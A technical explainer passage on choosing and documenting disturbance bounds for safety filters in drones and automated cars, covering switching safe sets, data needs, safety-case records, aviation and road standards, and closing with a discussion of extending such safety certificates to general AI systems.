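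In the hardware trials, the team simulated wind on real quadrotors by adding artificial disturbances to the measured velocities, so that the software reacted as if wind were pushing the drone. The drone crashed in four of five flights with naive switching and in none of five with the space-to-time filter. With so few flights, the filter's true crash rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. The team avoided real fans because the wind at the edge of a fan rises so sharply that it destabilises the drone, and because wind estimates from motion-capture data were too noisy to use. The method therefore needs wind that changes gradually and a sensor that can measure it.

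The filter also needs the right growth rate. A filter that always assumed the fastest possible growth would be verifiably safe but very conservative. The tested filter instead assumed that the rate it had just measured would continue. If the drone moves from steady wind into a region where the wind rises quickly, the filter underestimates the growth until its next measurement.

### Recomputing the safe set in flight

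Another approach is to start from the old safe set and correct it when the bound grows. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways to do this, one of which updates only the states near the edge of the set, where a larger disturbance affects safety first. Under a stronger disturbance, each round of the calculation removes states that the filter had wrongly treated as safe. The guarantee holds only once the calculation has converged and no such states remain.

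In one experiment, a small quadrotor flew through a passage with a real fan in it. The adaptive filter got it through in nine of ten flights, while the same filter without the updated disturbance bound failed in all ten. However, the drone's airflow sensor was simulated, and the team had fitted a bound to each fan speed beforehand, so the software did not have to estimate the new bound from a few seconds of flight.

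In these hardware tests, the updates ran two to five times a second. In another test, with an unexpected obstacle, the calculation converged in just under two seconds. The example drone finishes an emergency stop in 0.8 s, so near the ground the correction could come too late. The approach suits a drone that has enough clearance to wait for the correction when it meets the new wind. Tonkens and colleagues have used it in flight with at most four state variables.

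### Conditions for a safe switch

Let S(D) be the safe set for the bound D. A larger bound gives a smaller safe set, so every state in S(1.5) is also in S(0.5). The drone can therefore switch to the calm certificate as soon as it is certain that the air is calm. Only a switch to a larger bound is dangerous, and it is safe if three conditions hold:

- **Limited change.** Either the disturbance grows no faster than a known rate, or a reliable warning comes a known time before it jumps.
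- **A reachable refuge.** From every state that the calm certificate permits, the system can reach a refuge within that time, even if the disturbance grows as fast as the first condition allows.
- **Membership of the next safe set.** When the new bound takes effect, the state is already in the safe set for that bound.

The first two conditions make the third possible. The engineer has to remove from the calm safe set every state from which the drone could not reach safety in time. With 0.37 s of warning, the drone may sink at 2 m/s down to 0.6 m. Without warning, it must always stay in S(1.5), so the calm certificate provides no benefit.

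In *Invariance in Constrained Switching Systems*, Athanasopoulos, Smpoukis and Jungers (2017) study systems whose dynamics, disturbance set and constraints can all change, but only in a permitted order. They use a separate safe set for each stage in the order, and they too require every permitted change to take the state into the next stage's set.

In their simplest example, each step multiplies a number x by either −2 or 0.25, and never by −2 twice in a row. No single interval is safe at every stage, because multiplying by −2 takes some of its points outside. But if x is between −0.5 and 0.5 whenever −2 is allowed, it is between −1 and 1 after that multiplication, and the next step brings it back to within 0.25 of zero. The two intervals together are therefore safe. This depends on the assumed order, because multiplying by −2 twice in a row can take x from 0.5 to 2, which is outside both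 intervals.

A guaranteed minimum time between changes is a weaker form of protection. *Distributed switched model-based predictive control for distributed large-scale systems with switched topology* (2021) describes an earlier construction in which the system may be outside the next set when conditions change, as long as it can reach that set before the next change without breaking a limit along the way. This prevents trouble from building up over several changes. It does not help the drone at 0.6 m, which hits the ground after the first change no matter how long the wind then lasts.

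### Misjudged conditions

The reliability of a condition-dependent bound depends on how accurately the system identifies its conditions. Suppose 30 per cent of a drone's flights are windy and its wind detector misses 2 per cent of those. The drone then makes 0.6 per cent of its flights with too small a bound. If the engineer set each bound to fail in at most 0.1 per cent of flights, the detector's mistakes could cause six times as many failures as the bounds would with perfect detection.

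The software should use the larger bound by default and switch to the smaller one only on strong evidence that the air is calm. If it mistakes windy air for calm air, the drone can crash, whereas with the opposite mistake the drone loses 23 cm of height.

AL-Sunni and colleagues turn this principle into an algorithm. Their filter holds thousands of candidate models with different winds, drags and payloads, and checks how well each would have predicted the last few steps. It keeps every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best, and allows only commands that are safe under all of them. With a tolerance of zero, the filter uses only the best-fitting model, and with a very large tolerance it guards against the worst case over all the candidates. The true conditions need not be among the candidates, but the filter must keep at least one model that does not make commands look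 safer than they are. The proof does not specify what tolerance achieves this.

In the five-gate simulation, the wind reversed three times without warning, and the drone carried an unknown payload that raised its mass by 30 per cent. With the filter, the drone reached the goal safely in all 26 flights, compared with 62 to 88 per cent of flights with three other adaptive filters. Those filters were at a disadvantage because they did not model the payload's effect on the controls. In another test on varied courses, raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm, so some protection against misjudged conditions made the drone only slightly more cautious. The hardware tests all used a tolerance of zero, so they show fast adaptation but do not test this protection.

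The filter judged each model on the last 0.1 s of flight, but no record of calm flight, however long, can reveal wind that the drone has not yet entered. AL-Sunni and colleagues separately assume that a change of conditions does not by itself make the state violate the safety condition. This is again the requirement that the state belong to the next safe set, and their filter does not enforce it.

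Calibration can also account for the detector's mistakes if the engineer sorts the recorded flights by what the detector reported instead of by the true conditions. If the detector labeled some windy flights calm, their disturbances count towards the calm bound. This works only while the detector makes the same mistakes about as often as it did in the records.

Sensor error can also depend on conditions. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, point out that the adaptation methods described above do not explicitly account for uncertainty in the estimated state. A fixed margin for this uncertainty can be too small when the estimate is poor and needlessly cautious when it is good. They include the estimator's uncertainty in the state, so the safe set shrinks as the uncertainty grows. The estimator's equations also predict how its uncertainty will change, for instance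 as a vehicle moves away from the beacon it uses to locate itself, so the certificate can account for a worse estimate before it occurs. In simulation, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred with a filter that treated the estimate as exact. The guarantee applies to each moment separately, not to a whole run.

### The data cost of splitting

Every additional condition needs its own data. In the cruise-control study by Lee and colleagues, the corrected conformal bound exists only if

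√(ln(1/β)/(2N)) < δ,

where N is the number of samples, δ the permitted failure probability per step and 1 − β the required confidence per step. With the study's settings, δ is 0.022 and β is 0.015, so N must be at least about 4,300. The study had 10,000 samples. If the engineer splits them equally between dry, wet and icy roads, each condition gets 3,333 and the guarantee is lost for all three.

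Splitting has a drawback even when the guarantee still holds. Suppose the lead car behaves the same way in every condition, so splitting has no benefit. The table shows the average bound on the lead car's braking, in m/s², with the study's correction and with an exact binomial calculation.

| Samples per condition | Study's correction | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no split) | 2.10 | 1.64 |
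| 5,000 (two conditions) | 2.98 | 1.68 |
| 3,333 (three conditions) | No finite bound | 1.70 |

Most of the extra samples required are therefore due to the loose correction, and an engineer who wants to split the data should use the exact calculation. It needs only 189 samples for a finite bound, though they must still be independent.

The chances of error also add up across bounds. If each of three bounds is right with 85 per cent confidence, the confidence that all three are right could be as low as 55 per cent. Restoring 85 per cent overall requires 95 per cent confidence in each bound, which raises the minimum under the study's correction to about 5,400 samples per condition.

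Rare conditions are the hardest to bound, and they are often the most dangerous. If 1 per cent of the samples come from icy roads, there are only 100, too few even for the exact calculation. Pooling them with the wet-road samples would produce a bound, but it could fail to cover most of the icy samples. The engineer can collect more data on ice, use a physical limit or exclude icy roads from the operating domain.

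### A decision rule

The following order puts the simplest solution first:

1. Calculate what the system can do with the largest bound. If it can still do its task, use that bound everywhere.
2. If not, check whether the conditions are fixed before each trip. If they are, choose the bound before departure and keep it.
3. If they can change on the way, compare the warning that the system will get with the time it needs to reach the next safe set. Let the bound vary only if the warning is long enough.
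4. Check that each condition has enough data for its own bound, and that the bound allows for mistakes in recognising the condition.
5. If the third or fourth check fails, use the largest bound and change the task, the hardware or the operating domain to suit it.

Suppose an automated car is following another at 30 m/s and can count on braking at 4 m/s² on a dry road but only 3 m/s² on a wet one. Under the assumptions used earlier for following distance, it needs a gap of 103 m in the dry and 145 m in the wet. Keeping 145 m in all weather would cut the capacity of a dry lane from about 1,000 to 720 cars an hour. If the operator finds that unacceptable, the first step fails. The second fails too, because rain can start during a trip.

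For the third step, suppose the car is 103 m behind the lead car when it receives a warning of a wet stretch ahead. If it slows gently, at 1 m/s², the gap grows and the gap it needs shrinks. After 3.3 s and 95 m, it is travelling at 26.7 m/s with a gap of 108 m, which is enough for a wet road at that speed.

But 95 m of warning is not enough. If the lead car braked hard while the automated car was still slowing down, an emergency stop that began on the dry road would end on the wet one. The automated car has to finish adjusting while its whole stopping distance is still dry, which takes about 225 m of warning. Rain sensors and tyre-slip measurements cover only the road the car is already on, so neither can justify the shorter gap. Reports from vehicles further ahead might justify it if they are recent and reliable enough.

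If the automated car fails to detect the wet stretch and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the automated car can hit the lead car at 16 m/s. The automated car should therefore keep the 145 m gap by default and shorten it to 103 m only while it has confirmation that at least the next 225 m are dry. The fourth step then requires braking data from both wet and dry surfaces, sorted by the condition given in the road reports. If the reports cannot cover 225 m, the car should always keep the 145 m gap.

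## Documenting and assessing the assumptions in a safety case

An engineer who has chosen a bound also has to convince other people that it is right, usually with a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. For the drone, the main claim might be that it never hits the ground during a descent. The engineer then has to show that the proof is correct, that the software matches it, and that its assumptions hold wherever the drone flies. Reviewers can check most of the first two points at a desk, but the assumptions depend on the wind, the battery and the load, so each one needs its own evidence and a plan in case it fails.

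### A record for one assumption

One practical approach is to keep a separate record for each assumption. The example below covers the disturbance during an emergency stop, using made-up test results and the equivalent constant disturbance described earlier. The stopping distance is measured from the command, so this one number includes the effects of gusts, extra weight, a weak battery and delay.

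| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Equivalent downward disturbance in a stop from 2 m/s, equal to 4 − 2/d (in m/s²), where d is the stopping distance in metres |
| Operating domain | Wind up to 8 m/s at the landing site, load up to 0.5 kg, battery above 30 per cent, sinking speed up to 2 m/s (slower descents brake at the same height) |
| Bound | 1.7 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 0.87 m |
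| Form | One constant for the whole stop, exceeded in at most 1 stop in 1,000 |
| Data behind it | 400 stops at 10 sites, with a largest measured value of 1.5 m/s². The engineer added 0.1 for measurement error and 0.1 for stronger gusts. Controller version 3, filter version 2 |
| Margin to the critical value | The critical value is 1.89 m/s² if braking starts at an altimeter reading of 1 m and the altimeter reads up to 5 cm too high. The margin is 0.19 m/s² |
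| Test result | 2,995 new stops on 100 days at 12 other sites, with the same software. None measured above 1.6 m/s², the limit set in advance to allow for measurement error |
| Monitor | Average disturbance over each half-second between heights of 10 m and 2 m, with an alarm at 1.5 m/s² because measurement error can hide 0.2 m/s². A burst of full thrust at 10 m checks the brakes before each descent |
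| Response to violation | Climb to 10 m and fly to the alternative landing site. From 2 m, the drone can still stop against a disturbance of just under 3 m/s² |
| Owner | The head of flight safety, who can ground the fleet |
| Expiry | Any change of controller, filter, rotors or battery type, any stop that measures above 1.6 m/s², or 12 months |

The limit of 1 in 1,000 comes from the accident rate the operator accepted earlier. The test supports this limit with 95 per cent confidence, but only if the stops are independent. If exceedances depend on the day's weather, the 100 test days show only that exceedances occur on fewer than about 3 per cent of days. The record should include this weakness, and the operator could reduce the weakness by testing on more days, especially windy ones.

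The records also depend on one another. Suppose a purchasing manager replaces the altimeter with a cheaper one that can read 15 cm too high. The drone may then have only 0.85 m left when it starts to brake, and the critical value for the disturbance falls to 4 − 4/(2 × 0.85) = 1.65 m/s². This is below the bound of 1.7 m/s², so the proof fails although nobody has changed the disturbance record. Each record should therefore list the other records that its critical value depends on.

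### What standards and regulators ask for

Four especially relevant documents all leave the size of the bound to the developer. For other road users, IEEE 2846 and UN Regulation 157 add the requirements described earlier.

UL 4600 covers autonomous products that operate without human supervision. Its latest edition, the third, dates from March 2023. The standard sets goals instead of prescribing technology. In UL's example, a developer may use any sensors to detect objects, but the safety case must argue credibly that they will detect the relevant ones within the limits of the operating domain. UL 4600 describes its requirements as ["necessary, but possibly not sufficient"] for an acceptable safety case. According to UL, its lists of points to consider are not exhaustive, and design teams should add whatever else matters for their product and operating domain. A developer who has worked through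 every list may therefore still have missed a deviation.

Outsiders may not be able to check the assumptions in a safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that an assessment report describes how far a product conforms to the standard but does not include the contents of the safety case. A city that wants to know which downdraughts a delivery drone can withstand would have to ask for the safety case.

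ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), deals with road vehicles that work as designed but are still dangerous because the design is inadequate, including when its specification is inadequate. A disturbance bound that is too small fits this description, since the software can follow its specification and still cause a crash. The 2022 edition has sections on triggering conditions, which are circumstances that can set off a hazardous reaction, and on restricting a function to reduce the risk. It also covers activities during operation. A revision reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 is insufficient for highly automated vehicles and combines UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

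The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers assumptions in more detail in Issue 02 of its machine-learning guidance, from March 2024. Applicants should document the system's operating domain, limitations and assumptions. The permitted range of one condition may depend on another, so the drone's wind limit could be 8 m/s without a load and 6 m/s with one. Applicants should also define a more detailed domain for the machine-learning component and trace it back to the domain of the whole system. The component's domain can include properties such as the brightness of a camera image.

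These duties continue after approval. EASA asks applicants to record data that show whether the design assumptions still hold, and to set metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking them. The system must also be able to detect inputs from outside its domain and stay safe when they occur. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for a neural network. The method described earlier, which sets the network's permitted error before training, is one way to do this.

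Issue 02 leaves reinforcement learning to a later update, and EASA will initially not accept machine-learning components that contain items at the two highest assurance levels for airborne equipment. A proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with a remote human or no human, and EASA (2026) opened it for comments until 12 August 2026. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications in a notice of proposed amendment that responds to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving toward separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

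ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (active version 2021), applies most directly to safety filters. It describes how a monitor and a recovery function can supervise a component that has not gone through the usual aviation approval process, such as a neural network. Its "predefined bounds" limit the aircraft's behaviour, not the disturbances acting on it. For the drone, the predefined bound is the ground, and the trigger threshold is the height at which the filter starts to brake. The disturbance bound determines how far apart these two heights must be.

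The designer also has to calculate the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function are known to work:

coverage = (conditions covered by any recovery function) ∩ (conditions covered by any monitor).

If tests support emergency braking with loads up to 0.5 kg but support the monitor only up to 0.3 kg, coverage ends at 0.3 kg. The designer must ensure that the drone flies only within this coverage. ASTM also requires the designer to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms, which the drone's record does not yet include.

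### The assessor's questions

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants where the limits of the operating domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions. An assessor can ask more specific questions about a disturbance bound. Asking them in the order below saves work, because a bad answer to an early question makes the later ones irrelevant.

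| Question | Answers that should lead to rejection |
|---|---|
| 1. What exactly does the bound limit, and in which conditions? | "Normal wind", or a number without units or an operating domain |
| 2. Which deviations does the proof leave out? | "None", or a known deviation that appears in neither an assumption nor a list of exclusions |
| 3. Where did the number come from? | The simulator's largest gust, the most the task allows, or nobody remembers |
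| 4. Which controller and filter were running when the team collected the data? | An earlier version, with no new data and no allowance for the change |
| 5. What is the critical value when every other assumption is at its limit? | Nobody has calculated it, or it is below the bound |
| 6. What result would have shown that the bound was wrong? | The team chose the criterion after seeing the results, or tested on the data used to set the bound |
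| 7. How likely is an exceedance, and over what period? | A probability per time step presented as the safety of a whole flight, or a sample count that ignores correlation |
| 8. Can the monitor raise the alarm while the system can still reach safety? | The team has measured how often the monitor is right but not how long it takes |
| 9. Does the fallback need the assumption that has failed? | Yes, and nobody has tested it with that assumption broken |
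| 10. Who withdraws the certificate, and when? | Nobody has the authority, or the record never expires |

Some of these faults are easy to repair. An operator can appoint an owner in a day, but if a bound exceeds the critical value, the hardware, the task or the operating domain has to change. The assessor should also repeat the main calculation, which takes a minute for the drone and would have revealed the problem with the cheaper altimeter.

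### Extending certificates to general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes certificates of this kind for AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier's result can be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. In the drone's certificate, for example, the world model is the equation of motion with a disturbance of at most D, the specification is that the height stays above zero, and the verifier is the stopping calculation.

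According to the paper, developers could build the world model by training a simulator on data, having human experts check models produced with the help of machine learning, or deriving provably sound simplifications of physical laws. The model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possibilities, just as a conservative D overestimates the range of winds.

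The main objection is that nobody can set such limits in an open environment. Suppose an AI system writes emails for a company, and the specification is that no email leads to serious harm. An email's effect depends on what its readers do, and there is no limit on how people respond to a persuasive message comparable to the physical limit on how hard air can push a drone. If the world model allows readers to do anything, no email is provably safe, just as a car cannot be proved safe to leave the car park if other drivers may do anything physically possible. If the model assumes that readers will behave as they did in the past, the proof may not hold when the system writes something new.

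One reply is that the world model does not have to be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states that the necessary detail depends on the specification and on where the system will be used. If the specification is only that the email system never transfers money without approval, the verifier can examine the software that controls payments and ignore the people who read the emails. This makes the proof much more practical, but the narrower specification leaves some risks outside the certificate, such as an email misleading an employee into approving a payment.

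The paper also allows a set or a probability distribution of world models, so that safety need not depend on a single one. This helps if one of the models is close enough to reality. But suppose the probability of harm is at most one in a million under every model in the set, and there is a 1 per cent chance that none is adequate. The total probability of harm could then be about 1 per cent, almost all of it from the possibility that the models are wrong. Better proofs cannot reduce that risk, and in an open environment it is hard to see what data could establish the 1 per cent chance that no model is adequate.

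A monitor could compare the world model's predictions with events and stop the system when they differ, as ModelPlex does for physical machines. This works if the difference becomes visible before the harm is irreversible. A drone can detect a downdraught in half a second and climb, but an email's effects may take months to appear, and it cannot be recalled once someone has acted on it. The proposal is therefore most convincing for AI systems whose actions pass through a channel that engineers can measure and restrict, such as a valve, a motor or a payment system. For systems that act mainly by influencing people, its supporters would first have to show how to fill in the assumption record, starting with the quantity and its unit.
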